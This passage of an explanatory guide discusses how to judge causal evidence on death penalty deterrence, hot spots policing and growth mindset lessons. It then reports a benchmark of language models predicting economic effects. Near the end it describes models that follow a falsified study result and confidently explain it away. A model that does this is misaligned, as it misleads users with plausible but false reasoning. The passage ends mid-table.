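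### Identification and bounds

A larger dataset would reduce random error, but it would not show how many murders Texas would have had without the death penalty. Economists call this a problem of identification. An effect is identified if the data and the assumptions people are willing to make leave only one possible value for it. Manski and Pepper (2011), in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, illustrate the problem with four numbers. No state could use the death penalty in 1975, but 32 states with 70% of the population had made it legal again by 1977.

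| Homicides per 100,000 people | 1975 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| States that restored the death penalty | 10.3 | 9.7 |
| States that did not | 8.0 | 6.9 |

These figures support three different answers:

- Homicides in the states that restored the death penalty fell by 0.6. This is the effect of the law if nothing else would have changed their homicide rate.
- In 1977 those states had 2.8 more homicides per 100,000 than the others. This is the effect if the two groups would otherwise have had the same rate.
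- Homicides fell by 0.6 in one group and by 1.1 in the other, so the death penalty appears to have added 0.5. This difference-in-differences estimate is the effect if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

Manski and Pepper then ask what remains if we drop these assumptions. State homicide rates in the two years never exceeded 32.8, so they suppose only that the unknown rates lay between 0 and 35. If every state had had the death penalty in 1977, the national rate would have been

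0.7 × 9.7 + 0.3 × (0 to 35) = 6.8 to 17.3

If no state had had it, the rate would have been

0.3 × 6.9 + 0.7 × (0 to 35) = 2.1 to 26.6

The effect is the difference between the two rates. At one extreme it is 6.8 − 26.6, or −19.8, and at the other it is 17.3 − 2.1, or 15.2. These limits are called bounds. They are different from a confidence interval, because they would be just as wide if the figures contained no random error at all. To narrow them, a researcher has to assume more:

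| Assumption | Effect on homicides per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Unknown rates lie between 0 and 35 | −19.8 to 15.2 |
| The effect was also the same in both years | −9.6 to 15.2 |
| Both groups of states would also have followed the same trend | −1.9 to 8.3 |
| The effect was also the same in both groups | 0.5 |

Only the last row gives a definite answer on whether the death penalty raises or lowers homicide, and its assumption is hard to defend because states that choose the death penalty may differ from those that reject it. Other assumptions can give the opposite answer. The example also measures the effect of having a death penalty law, and it can't show what frequent executions would do because the United States carried out only one execution in 1977. It is useful for showing how much of a precise-looking answer comes from the researcher's assumptions.

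### No evidence, and evidence of no effect

The US National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) reviewed this research and concluded that the studies were "not informative" about whether capital punishment decreases, increases or has no effect on homicide. It recommended against using them to decide policy.

It gave two main reasons besides the untestable assumptions. The policy question is whether execution deters more murders than the alternative, usually a very long prison sentence, but none of the studies accounted for how severe the alternative was. States that execute more people may also imprison murderers for longer, and the studies can't separate the two effects. The studies also relied on guesses about how potential murderers judge the risk of execution. Even researchers disagree about how to calculate that risk, partly because states had executed only 15%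 of the people sentenced to death since 1976.

The committee distinguished a lack of evidence for an effect from evidence that there is no effect. Evidence of no effect would require a credible estimate with a narrow range around zero. If a sound study showed that each execution changed the number of murders by at most one in either direction, a model could say that executions have little effect. A range from 82 more murders to 119 fewer also includes zero, but it is too wide to show that executions don't deter murder. The committee also doubted the assumptions behind the estimates, so even a narrow range from these studies would not have persuaded it.

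Donohue and Wolfers go a little further. They are confident that any effect is not large, because a large one should have appeared in nearly 70 years of data from all 50 states. Eight versions of the analysis on their longest panel, which covers 1934 to 2000, gave results between no change and almost four additional murders per execution. The committee's objections apply to those estimates too, so the estimates are weak evidence that executions cause murders. But simple arithmetic rules out some of the most extreme claims. One analysis of national trends implied that each execution prevented about 150 murders. At that rate, the 65 executions in 2003 would have prevented 9,750 murders, and the country would have had about 60% more homicides without them.

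An AI model can therefore reject the largest estimates while treating the direction of the effect as unknown. The committee also pointed out that deterrence is only one consideration in judging the death penalty, alongside moral arguments, mistaken executions, discrimination and cost.

### What extra policing does at a hot spot

Hot spots policing concentrates police work on small places, such as a block, a street corner or a building. Such places account for about half of a city's crime. Police may patrol them more, or they may try to change whatever attracts crime there, an approach called problem-oriented policing. Unlike a state legislature deciding on the death penalty, a police department can choose by lottery which hot spots get the extra attention, so researchers don't need to assume that the treated places were like the others.

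Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, collected 65 studies containing 78 tests, of which 62 reported noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. Of the 65 studies, 27 were randomised trials. The review appeared through the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes systematic reviews of social programmes, and it covered studies found by February 2017. The average effect was smaller in the more rigorous designs:

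| Tests included | Average reduction in crime (SD) |
|---|---|
| Comparisons without a lottery | 0.17 |
| All tests | 0.13 |
| Randomised trials | 0.11 |
| 19 randomised trials in a separate, stricter review | about 0.05 |

All four averages are statistically significant, but it is hard to tell from them how much crime the police prevented. An effect measured in SD depends on how much crime varies between the places in the study. If extra patrols prevent 16 crimes out of 100, the effect is 0.4 SD when the standard deviation between places is 40 crimes, and 0.1 SD when it is 160. Hot spots studies cover everything from single buildings to whole police districts, so the same percentage reduction can look large in one study and small in another.

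Braga and Weisburd (2020), in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?*, recalculated 60 of the tests using a ratio. If crime falls from 100 to 80 incidents at the patrolled hot spots and from 100 to 95 at the others, the ratio is 0.80 divided by 0.95, or 0.84. This means the patrols reduced crime by 16% relative to what would otherwise have happened. Braga and Weisburd found the same 16% reduction on average, while the older measure had implied about 8%.

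Both have run hot spots experiments, and a change of measure that doubles the apparent benefit deserves some scrutiny. The change is fairly well justified, since other researchers had already recommended the ratio for counts of events. But the 16% average includes studies that weren't randomised. If the average for randomised trials is lower by the same proportion as when effects are measured in standard deviations, it would be about 13%. Given the stricter review, it could be even lower.

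### Where the crime goes

A reduction in crime at the hot spots is less useful if offenders just move to the next street, which criminologists call displacement. Displacement can also bias the experiment. Suppose two hot spots have 100 crimes each, and patrols at one push ten crimes to the other. The patrolled spot now has 90 crimes and the comparison spot has 110, so the patrols appear to have reduced crime by 18%, although the total has not changed.

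Braga and colleagues found that crime near the treated hot spots was more likely to fall than to rise, perhaps because offenders don't know exactly where the patrols stop or find fewer opportunities nearby. In a Philadelphia trial, foot patrols displaced some crime but still prevented an estimated net 53 violent crimes. The results for larger areas are less encouraging. *A location discrete choice model of crime* describes a review of 20 quasi-experiments in medium-sized and large areas that found neither significant displacement nor a significant spread of benefits.

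The most demanding test so far was in Bogotá, where in 2016 the city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services such as lighting and cleaning, both, or neither. Most earlier trials involved a few dozen hot spots, too few to detect displacement spread thinly over many streets. Christopher Blattman, Donald Green, Daniel Ortega and Santiago Tobón evaluated the experiment. In the early version of their evaluation that Braga and colleagues included in their review, the patrols alone did not significantly reduce crime on the treated streets. Property crime appeared to move to nearby streets, where it rose by more than it fell on the treated streets.

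In the final paper, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), Blattman and colleagues concluded that the two policies could not have reduced the city's total crime by more than 2% or 3%. They also found tentative evidence that homicides and rapes fell by about 5%. One explanation is that a thief can move to a target a street away, while someone who attacks in anger is less likely to go elsewhere. The total could therefore hide a real reduction in the most serious crimes, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence against a large fall in total crime.

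The Bogotá result doesn't overturn the earlier trials, because it comes from one city, most of the other studies are American, and doubling the patrols on a street is only one form of hot spots policing. But it makes promising a city-wide reduction from results on individual blocks much riskier. An experiment in Dallas shows the same gap on a smaller scale. Crime fell by 21% at the treated hot spots relative to the others, but there was no significant difference across whole police beats.

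Arithmetic explains some of this gap. If hot spots account for half of a city's crime and police reduce crime in all of them by 16%, the city's total falls by 8%, provided no crime moves elsewhere. A department that can cover only a fifth of the hot spots would reduce the total by about 1.6%, which would be hard to distinguish from the usual changes in crime. Covering all of them might spread patrols too thin to work.

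### Lasting effects and public trust

Most trials last for months, so they are weak evidence about what happens after several years. In Kansas City, foot patrols significantly reduced violent crime in the first 30 days, but not over the whole study. Offenders may have learned where the patrols went, or the officers may have lost interest. It is also hard to say how much policing is enough, because departments have only recently begun to track patrols closely. *An algorithmic strategy for measuring police presence with GPS data* calls measuring police presence at hot spots a critical gap in the research.

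Only seven of the 65 studies that Braga and colleagues reviewed looked at relations between police and residents, and their results differ. In St. Louis County, directed patrols temporarily reduced residents' trust in the police, while problem-oriented policing did not. After both programmes ended, residents were more willing to cooperate with the police than before. The Bogotá programme had no detectable effect on opinions of the police. This is too little evidence for a model to tell a city council that hot spots policing has no effect on trust.

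A newer trial suggests that how officers behave matters. In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (2022), David Weisburd and colleagues compared two groups of officers at hot spots in three American cities. One group had intensive training in treating people fairly and respectfully. Those officers made far fewer arrests, residents were less likely to think police harassed people, and recorded crime was 14% lower than at the other group's hot spots. But residents' views of police legitimacy did not differ significantly. Both groups worked at hot spots, so the trial can't show whether hot spots policing itself increases or reduces trust.

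### Who repeats the studies, and who runs them

Hot spots policing is unusual in criminology because so many departments have tested it. Susan McNeeley and Jessica Warner, in *Replication in criminology* (2015), examined five criminology journals from 2006 to 2010 and found that replications made up just over 2% of the articles. A model will therefore seldom find a direct replication of a crime study and will usually have to fall back on a base rate. The published replications tended to conflict with the original studies, but this doesn't mean that most criminology is wrong, because journals may prefer surprising replications.

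When trials are repeated, it matters who ran them. Anthony Petrosino and Haluk Soydan (2005) analysed 300 randomised trials of programmes meant to stop people from committing crimes. The average effect was about 0.47 SD when a programme's developers also evaluated it, and close to zero when outside researchers did.

In 2009 the criminologist Manuel Eisner set out two explanations for why programme developers find larger effects when they evaluate their own programmes. What he called the cynical view is that developers have money or reputations at stake and make many small choices in the analysis that favour their programme. The high-fidelity view is that developers know how the programme should work and make sure staff deliver it properly, so the larger effects are real.

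Hot spots trials show how researchers can improve a programme's delivery by being involved in it. In an early experiment in Jersey City, officers resisted the programme and did little in the first months, so the organisers brought in new leadership, more training and a system for checking the work. Without these changes, the trial might have measured a programme that officers barely carried out. Braga and colleagues noted possible delivery problems in 21 of the 65 studies, including four with faulty technology.

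But close supervision can also make a programme look more effective than it would be in ordinary use. In another Jersey City study, the researchers dropped one of three hot spots from the evaluation because police were doing too little there. That is reasonable for learning whether the policing works when officers carry it out, but a police chief wants to know what will happen in a department where some officers won't carry it out.

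Researchers could separate the explanations by measuring how well staff delivered the programmes in trials run by developers and by outsiders. If the gap disappears among programmes delivered equally well, better delivery is the likely cause, and if it remains, bias becomes more likely. Brandon Welsh, Anthony Braga and Meghan Hollis-Peel looked for a similar gap in policing research in 2012 and found little sign of one, though there were few studies and Braga has evaluated many such programmes himself. Petrosino and Soydan found their gap in programmes for individual offenders, so it may not apply to patrols.

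Under either explanation, a city that adopts a programme without its developers should expect a smaller effect than the developers reported. Paying for training and supervision would help only if the effect is smaller because of how the programme is delivered.

### How confident a model should be

These probabilities are judgements that fit the evidence above. The claims about policing concern a typical programme of extra patrols in a large city:

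| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Crime falls at the hot spots while the programme lasts | 90% |
| The reduction at the hot spots is at least 10% | 50% |
| Total crime in the city falls by at least 5% | 10% |
| Executions reduce murders | No figure that rests on the research |
| Each execution prevents ten or more murders | Below 10% |

If a user insists on a number for deterrence, a model could say 50%, but it should explain that this reflects ignorance. Donohue and Wolfers say that reading the studies should leave a person's beliefs largely unchanged. The 50% for a reduction of at least 10% at the hot spots comes from dozens of trials whose average is near that threshold, so one more trial should change it only slightly, whereas a single credible study of executions could change the deterrence figure a great deal.

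A cautious model might tell both users that "the evidence is mixed". The police chief would think patrols at hot spots are as likely to fail as to work. If claims like the one that patrols work are true nine times in ten, giving them 90% instead of 50% cuts the average Brier score from 0.25 to 0.09. The user who asked about executions would be misled into thinking that good studies support each side and that the truth probably lies between them, when the research can't show which side is right.

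## Growth mindset lessons and effects that vary between schools

Trials of hot spots policing don't make clear how far a result from one city applies in another. It is easier to study how results vary between schools, because a single trial can cover dozens of them. Researchers have tested growth mindset lessons in many such trials and still disagree about whether they work.

Carol Dweck, a psychologist at Stanford University, argues that pupils who believe intelligence can grow will take on harder work and recover better from failure than pupils who think it is fixed. If so, teaching the belief should raise grades. According to the Hechinger Report's *Does growth mindset matter?*, the idea took off after Dweck's best-selling 2006 book, and an industry of consultants grew up around it. But people who hold the belief tend to do only slightly better academically. *To What Extent and Under Which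 Circumstances Are Growth Mind-Sets Important to Academic Achievement?* (Sisk et al., 2018) pooled data on 365,915 people and found that mindset accounted for about 1% of the variation in achievement.

### From 91 pupils to 65 schools

The best-known early trial, published in 2007, had only 91 pupils. Macnamara and Burgoyne (2022) recount in *Do Growth Mindset Interventions Impact Students' Academic Achievement?* that 48 attended growth mindset sessions and 43 attended other sessions. Grades did not rise in the growth mindset group but fell in the other group, and the researchers interpreted the difference as a benefit. In a trial of this size that compares only final grades, a gap must reach about 0.41 SD to be significant. If the true gain were 0.1 SD, such a trial would find a significant gain about 7% of the time, and its estimate would then be at least four times too large.

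The largest American trial, the National Study of Learning Mindsets, avoided most of these problems (Yeager, Hanselman and colleagues, 2019, *A national experiment reveals where a growth mindset improves achievement*). It used a random sample of ordinary public high schools. Of the 139 schools selected, 65 took part and supplied grades, for 12,490 pupils aged 14 and 15. A computer randomly assigned each pupil either growth mindset lessons or similar lessons on how the brain works, in two online sessions of about 25 minutes. Teachers did not know which lessons each pupil received.

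Yeager and colleagues' preregistered analysis focused on pupils whose grades were in the lower half of their school. By the end of the year, those who had the growth mindset lessons averaged 0.10 grade points higher on a four-point scale, or 0.11 SD. The share averaging below 2.0 fell from 46% to 41%.

MDRC, a research organisation that had processed the grades, then ran its own analysis. Its report, *Using a Growth Mindset Intervention to Help Ninth-Graders* (Zhu, Garcia and colleagues, 2019), found a gain of 0.05 grade points (0.04 SD) across all pupils, the same gain in grade points that Yeager and colleagues found. For lower achievers, MDRC found a gain of 0.06 grade points, while Yeager and colleagues found 0.10. MDRC left out two schools with unclear records, limited the weight given to any one pupil, and excluded pupils with no earlier grades from the comparison for lower achievers.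 With those pupils included, the gain was 0.07. All of these choices are defensible, so a model should give a range of 0.06 to 0.10 grade points for lower achievers.

### Two English trials

The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that pays for trials in English schools, has tested growth mindset lessons twice. In the first trial, in 36 schools, pupils who attended workshops made two months' extra progress, according to the charity's *Changing Mindsets – first trial*. Tes, a magazine for teachers, reports that the gain was not statistically significant and that training teachers without running workshops had no effect.

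The second trial was much larger, with 5,018 pupils in the last year of primary school at 101 schools, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF publishes new evaluation reports*. Teachers attended short courses and then taught a session a week for eight weeks, as NIESR's *Changing Mindsets* describes. The pupils made no extra progress in literacy or maths, and neither did the poorer pupils among them. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Changing Mindsets* rates this finding as highly secure. It suggests that the trial may have shown no gain because most teachers in the comparison schools already knew the approach, and over a third had attended training days on it.

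This result is less precise than you would expect from the number of pupils, because the trial compared whole schools, and schools differ for many reasons. If 5% to 10% of the variation in scores lies between schools after adjusting for earlier results, the standard error would be roughly 0.05 to 0.07 SD. An estimate of zero would then be compatible with a true gain of 0.1 SD, about what Yeager and colleagues found for lower achievers.

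### Two reviews, three weeks apart

In autumn 2022 the same journal published two meta-analyses online with opposite conclusions. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of growth mindset interventions* (Burnette, Billingsley and colleagues, 2022) found that the lessons can help the pupils most likely to benefit. Macnamara and Burgoyne concluded that the apparent gains probably come from poor study design, flawed reporting and bias.

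| Studies included | Average effect (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Burnette and colleagues, target groups with good delivery | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.22 |
| Macnamara and Burgoyne, all 63 studies | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| Macnamara and Burgoyne, 13 studies where pupils' mindsets changed | 0.04 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Macnamara and Burgoyne, six highest-quality studies | 0.02 | −0.06 to 0.10 |

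The first two rows could both be right. If the lower-achieving half of pupils gain 0.10 SD and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is 0.05 SD, which is close to what happened in the American trial. In *Why Meta-Analyses of Growth Mindset and Other Interventions Should Follow Best Practices*, Tipton, Bryan and colleagues (2023) therefore want reviewers to ask where an effect is stronger or weaker, as well as whether it exists. Schools need the average if they would give the lessons to everyone, but the figure for struggling pupils if they would give them only to that group.

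The figure for the group is only useful if the researchers chose the group before they saw the results. Burnette and colleagues used whichever pupils the original researchers had singled out, which differed from study to study. In *A Spotlight on Bias in the Growth Mindset Intervention Literature* (2023), Macnamara and Burgoyne object that researchers often choose such groups after seeing the results. Choosing groups this way could easily create an effect this large. If a lesson does nothing and a researcher looks at four separate groups of pupils, each with a standard error of 0.10 SD, the best of the four will show a gain of about 0.10 SD on average.

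Macnamara and Burgoyne also criticise the quality of the trials. In 94% of them, the treated pupils got something besides the growth mindset message, such as encouragement to work harder. Researchers known to profit from good results reported gains two and a half times as often as others. Dweck told The Hechinger Report that, as far as she knew, none of the leading researchers make money from any mindset product, but Macnamara and Burgoyne also count paid speaking as a financial interest. But Gazmuri (2025), in *Can growth mindset interventions improve academic achievement?*, points out that two of the six studies they selected as the best lost nearly 60% of their pupils before the end. The combined estimate from the six is also too imprecise to rule out a gain of 0.10 SD.

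Tipton and colleagues reanalysed Macnamara and Burgoyne's studies with Burnette's method and found an effect of 0.09 SD overall and 0.15 SD for pupils at risk of poor grades. This may not show that the statistical method caused the disagreement because, according to Macnamara and Burgoyne's reply, Tipton and colleagues also altered the data for 22 of the 63 studies beyond what the method required. In one study, the treated pupils had improved less than the others, an effect of −0.16 SD. Tipton and colleagues replaced this with two positive effects that did not account for where the pupils had started. They did not make the same change to another study, where it would have lowered the effect.

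Gazmuri reports that Macnamara and Burgoyne then applied Burnette's method to their own unaltered data and got much the same results. So the conflict comes mainly from which numbers the reviewers took from each study, much as data cleaning mattered more than statistical models in the DACA experiment. Macnamara and Burgoyne made debatable choices too. For the American trial, they used an early draft that put the gain among lower achievers at 0.08 SD, instead of the published paper, which put it at 0.11 SD.

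Gazmuri's newer review covers 24 randomised trials and doesn't average their results. The strongest trials found effects between −0.01 and 0.065 SD. This is good evidence against a large gain for whole classes, but Gazmuri looked at effects on all the pupils in each trial, so the review can't show whether struggling pupils gain more.

### The average and the next school

Even a reliable average may not apply to a particular school. In an invented example, many trials give an estimated mean effect of 0.05 SD for a lesson, with a standard error of 0.02. The true effect also varies between schools, and this heterogeneity has a standard deviation of 0.10.

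The average is 2.5 standard errors above zero, so with no other evidence it has about a 99% chance of being positive. For a school that has not tried the lesson, we have to add the variation between schools:

uncertainty for a new school = √(0.02² + 0.10²) = 0.102

The mean effect is about half of this larger uncertainty, so the lesson has about a 69% chance of helping in the new school. A 95% prediction interval, the likely range for the effect in one new school, extends 1.96 times that uncertainty on either side of the mean.

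| | Average across schools | One new school |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess (SD) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 95% interval (SD) | 0.01 to 0.09 | −0.15 to 0.25 |
| Chance of any gain | 99% | 69% |
| Chance of a gain above 0.10 SD | 1% | 31% |

The first interval is a confidence interval for the mean effect, and the second is a prediction interval for the effect in a new school. Even if more trials established the mean exactly, the chance of a gain in the new school would still be 69%. A better prediction would require knowing why the effect varies between schools.

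The calculation assumes that the new school resembles those in the trials and that effects follow a bell curve. It also needs a good estimate of the spread, which is harder to get than a good estimate of the mean. Yeager and colleagues estimated the spread between schools at 0.09 grade points for lower achievers. Combined with their average gain of 0.10 (standard error 0.03), that gives about an 85% chance of a gain in a new school and a prediction interval from −0.09 to 0.29 grade points. Zhu and colleagues used nearly the same data and found no significant variation between schools for these pupils (P = 0.905), with results differing by less than chance alone would normally produce.

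Burnette and colleagues report a prediction interval of −0.08 to 0.35 SD for target groups. That implies roughly a 90% chance that another well-run programme would help pupils in these groups, provided the average of 0.14 SD isn't inflated. If the average is inflated, the whole interval should shift down.

### How well one evaluation predicts another

In *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* (2020), the economist Eva Vivalt studied the same problem using about 15,000 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of programme, such as cash transfers and deworming, in developing countries. For the typical combination of programme and outcome, a prediction about another study would get the direction of the effect right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

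Predictions of effect size were worse. When Vivalt used a programme's average effect to predict the result of a similar study, the typical error was about two and a half times that average. If past studies averaged 0.10 SD, the prediction for another study would typically be off by about 0.25 SD. Government-run programmes also had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after controlling for study size.

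These figures come from development programmes, which vary more in content and setting than two online lessons do, so a model shouldn't apply the 61% directly to American high schools. But the figure is still a good reason not to rely on one successful trial alone to predict results elsewhere.

### Can "it depends on context" excuse any failure?

If effects really vary between schools, some replications will fail even though the original finding was right. But people can also defend any finding by blaming failed replications on this variation. *Individual Responses versus Aggregate Group-Level Results* criticises mindset researchers for moving from claims of large general gains to claims about the groups and settings where lessons work best. Changing a claim in response to evidence is reasonable, but the new claim has to be specific enough that further evidence could show it to be wrong.

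A defender of growth mindset lessons could point out that pupils in the second English trial were younger than the American pupils, that teachers rather than a computer gave the lessons, or that the comparison schools already used similar ideas. Random variation between schools isn't enough to explain the result, because it mostly cancels out in a large trial. If effects varied between schools with a spread of 0.10 SD, the average across 50 treated schools would vary by only about 0.014 SD. A defender therefore needs an explanation that applies to most of the schools, or must appeal to the trial's imprecision.

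Researchers can test each of these reasons. If the comparison teachers' knowledge hid a real gain, they should find one by comparing treated schools with schools where teachers had never heard of growth mindsets. If the problem was delivery by teachers, the online version should work in England. Until someone runs such a test, a model should count the English result as evidence against the lessons and lower its forecast, especially for younger pupils taught by their own teachers.

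### When to believe a moderator

Researchers call a feature that changes the size of an effect a moderator. The American trial is a good place to test claims about moderators because Yeager and colleagues named two features of schools in advance: the school's past results and how willing its pupils were to take on hard work. They measured willingness by letting pupils in the comparison group choose between easy and difficult maths problems. Zhu and colleagues tested both features again, along with several others:

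| Who is supposed to gain more | Their gain (grade points) | Gain for the others | P value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-achieving pupils | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.001 |
| Lower achievers in schools where pupils choose hard problems | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.006 |
| Lower achievers in schools with middling results | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.278 |
| Poorer pupils | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.201 |
| Pupils who began with a more fixed mindset | 0.06 | 0.05 or less | 0.581 |

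The P value has to be for the difference between the groups. The gain was statistically significant in schools with middling results and not in the others, but the difference between those gains could easily be due to chance. More comparisons also make a false positive more likely. With five independent tests and no real differences, there is a 23% chance that at least one P value will be below 0.05. A common correction divides that threshold by five, to 0.01, and the first two claims in the table still pass.

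The results for poorer pupils show why a moderator needs to be tested in new data. Sisk and colleagues had found some signs that poorer pupils might benefit more. In the American trial they benefited less, though the difference was not statistically significant, and in the second English trial they gained nothing.

The claim about hard problems is more promising, but it comes from one trial. Yeager and colleagues (2022), in *Teacher Mindsets Help Explain Where a Growth-Mindset Intervention Does and Doesn't Work*, reported that teachers' own mindsets also mattered, but they used the same trial, so this isn't an independent check. Schools where pupils choose hard problems may also have better teaching or calmer classrooms, and any of these could explain why the lessons worked better there. Yeager and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the schools' norms and did not change them. They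 also say that the opposite pattern was plausible, because the lessons could have made up for unsupportive classmates. A theory that could explain either result gets less support from the one that occurred, although registering the test in advance still protects against choosing a moderator after seeing the results.

A convincing next step would be for researchers to predict which new schools will gain from the lessons, and by how much, and then run a trial in them. Better still, they could encourage pupils in randomly chosen schools to take on hard work, and see whether the lessons help more there. Without such evidence, a model could mention peer norms as a possible reason that effects differ between schools, but should adjust its forecast for a particular school only slightly.

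### Small effects that may be worth buying

An effect of 0.04 SD is ordinary for a large education trial, even though it sounds negligible. The 141 trials that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis reviewed had a mean effect of 0.06 SD. Yeager and colleagues cite a median of 0.03 SD for promising secondary school programmes that the American government funded and tested. Zhu and colleagues place 0.04 SD at about the 40th percentile of 481 results from 242 randomised trials. Matthew Kraft later found a median of 0.10 SD across 747 trials, but these include many small studies, which tend to report larger effects.

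A model can use this record as a starting point for any new school programme. Suppose true effects average 0.06 SD, with a spread of 0.05, and a new trial reports 0.20 SD. If the trial's confidence interval is 0.30 SD wide, the average width in the review by Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, the best estimate of the programme's effect is only about 0.10 SD, because the trial is too imprecise to move the estimate far from the average.

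Kraft argues in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (2020) that officials should judge an effect against its cost and how easily schools can expand the programme. He calls effects below 0.05 SD small, those from 0.05 to 0.20 medium, and larger ones large. A small effect can be good value if the programme is cheap. Zhu and colleagues mention a reading programme that raised grades by 0.07 SD at a cost of $1,931 per pupil, or about $276 for every 0.01 SD. The online mindset lessons take less than an hour and the materials are free. If an hour of school time is worth $15 per pupil, the lessons cost about $4 for every 0.01 SD. They would still be much cheaper than the reading programme for the same gain if their true effect were a quarter as large.

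That argument works for the short online version but less well for eight weeks of sessions with teacher training. It also requires the effect to be real, since a lesson that does nothing isn't worth even a low price. Gazmuri, who is sceptical, advises schools against spending much time or money on mindset lessons but considers them reasonable when the cost is negligible.

If an American high school asked whether to give the online lessons to its struggling pupils, a model could estimate about an 80% chance of some gain and about a 5% chance of a gain above 0.20 SD. For an English primary school considering the eight-week version, a 55% chance of any gain would be more reasonable. These estimates are judgements, and the one for the English school is lower mainly because the closest trial found no gain.

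## How models answer questions about economic effects

The probabilities given so far for wages, policing and school lessons are what a careful model could say. Actual models often answer differently. They can get the direction of an effect wrong, be too sure of the right direction, or hedge every answer alike. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance that a job-training scheme raises employment:

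| Answer | Stated chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 70% | 0.21 |
| Wrong direction | 20% | 0.46 |
| Too much confidence | 98% | 0.29 |
| Blanket caution | 50% | 0.25 |

Blanket caution is the least harmful of the three faults here, but it leaves a model giving about the same probability to true claims as to false ones. Moving every answer towards 50% would help an overconfident model, but it wouldn't correct answers that get the direction of an effect wrong, and moving them too far would produce blanket caution.

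### One question in three versions

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict the direction of economic effects. The researchers used a language model to extract 10,490 pairs of a treatment and an outcome, such as a minimum wage rise and employment, from 2,595 papers in eight leading economics and finance journals. Each pair has a short description of the setting and one of four answers: positive, negative, none (no statistically significant effect) or mixed (effects that differ between groups or analyses). These answers form the answer key and record what each paper reported from its preferred analysis.

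One question is about government spending in the United States since 1981. The model reads a description of the setting and predicts how extra spending affected total output. In a second version, it also reads about a related study of American data from 1955 to 2014, which found a positive effect. In a third version, Lee and colleagues change the related study's result to "negative" without telling the model. GPT-5.2 answered "positive" all three times. In the third version, it gave a plausible explanation for the false negative result, attributing it to a different mix of monetary and fiscal policy.

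The 19 models were four from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro), five from OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2), three from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), and seven open Llama and Qwen models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

### When a related study points the other way

When models were given only a description of one setting, the best ones matched the published answer about 84% of the time in economics and 83% in finance. The averages across models were 69% and 67%. When models were also given a related study, they matched the published answer 75% of the time on average, but only 44% of the time on the 124 of 415 questions where the two studies disagreed.

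This isn't a fall from 84% to 44%, because the first figure is for the best models and the second is an average over all 19. The 124 questions were also harder to begin with:

| Published results of the two studies | No related study shown | Related study shown | Unrelated study shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree (291 questions) | 83% | 88% | 79% |
| Disagree (124 questions) | 56% | 44% | 52% |

The contrary study therefore lowered the average model's accuracy by about 12 percentage points. The related study agreed with the target 70% of the time, so it's reasonable to lean towards it, and any forecaster who does will be less accurate where the two disagree. But overall, the models were right 74.8% of the time with the related study and 75.1% without it, so the extra evidence didn't help them. Copying the related study's answer every time would have scored 70%. An official who pastes a foreign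 study into a chat and asks about their own country could easily get a worse answer than if they had pasted nothing.

Accuracy varied widely between models. Where the studies disagreed, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 81% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 66%, and Qwen3 8B 14%. Gemini may have memorized some of the papers. When Lee and colleagues gave it 68 questions and asked which papers they came from, it named the title, an author and the journal for 78% of them. It was no more accurate on papers it could name, but a model can memorize a finding without memorizing the paper's title. On 101 questions whose target papers came out after August 2025, Gemini's overall accuracy was 82%, compared with 91% on the main set. The average for all 19 models fell by less than three percentage points, so memorization probably explains little of the general pattern.

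Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 reason for longer on samples of 100 questions. Accuracy hardly changed when the related study's result was genuine, but it fell by about ten points when the result was false, because the models followed the false result more often.

### Null effects and stated confidence

Models did worst when a study found no significant effect. On average across versions of the test, they got 78% of positive effects right, 64% of negative ones, 35% of mixed ones and only 19% of null ones. Picking among the four answers at random would get 25% of the null effects right.

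That doesn't prove the models were overconfident. Suppose a model gives "positive" a 50% chance, "negative" 30%, and the other two answers 10% each. "Positive" is its best single answer, so it will miss every null effect even if all its probabilities are right. The answer key makes this worse by treating "not significant" as "none". A model that correctly predicts a small gain gets no credit if the study was too small to detect that gain.

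Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o's internal probabilities to measure its confidence. For null findings in finance, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.84, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. This figure does not by itself show poor calibration, because they calculated it only on questions whose published answer was "none". A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives "positive" an 80% chance every time will be wrong on every question that turns out to be null, and will have a gap of 0.8 on those questions. Testing calibration requires grouping questions by the confidence stated beforehand, not by the published answer.

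They also removed the description of the setting and let GPT-4o answer "unknown", which it did for only 7% of the economics questions and 9% of the finance ones. This is better evidence that GPT-4o readily commits to an answer, although committing may have been reasonable. In a separate test, the 19 models averaged 68% accuracy without the setting and 74% with it, so a guess from the treatment and outcome alone was usually right.

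Models also seldom propose null effects unprompted. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 models propose hypotheses for puzzles taken from scientists' own papers. The scientists had predicted an absence of effect in only 0.8% of papers, and every model predicted one much less often. In 91% of the cases where the scientists had predicted a null effect, none of the models did. Bao and colleagues suggest publication bias as one cause, since the published research used to train models contains few null results. Most of the papers were in biology and medicine, and proposing a hypothesis differs from judging a policy, but a model that rarely considers "no effect" is unlikely to give it enough weight.

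### Three economists on the same questions

Lee and colleagues also gave three economists ten questions from each version of the test. The table compares them with the 12 commercial models on the same questions:

| Questions | Economists | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
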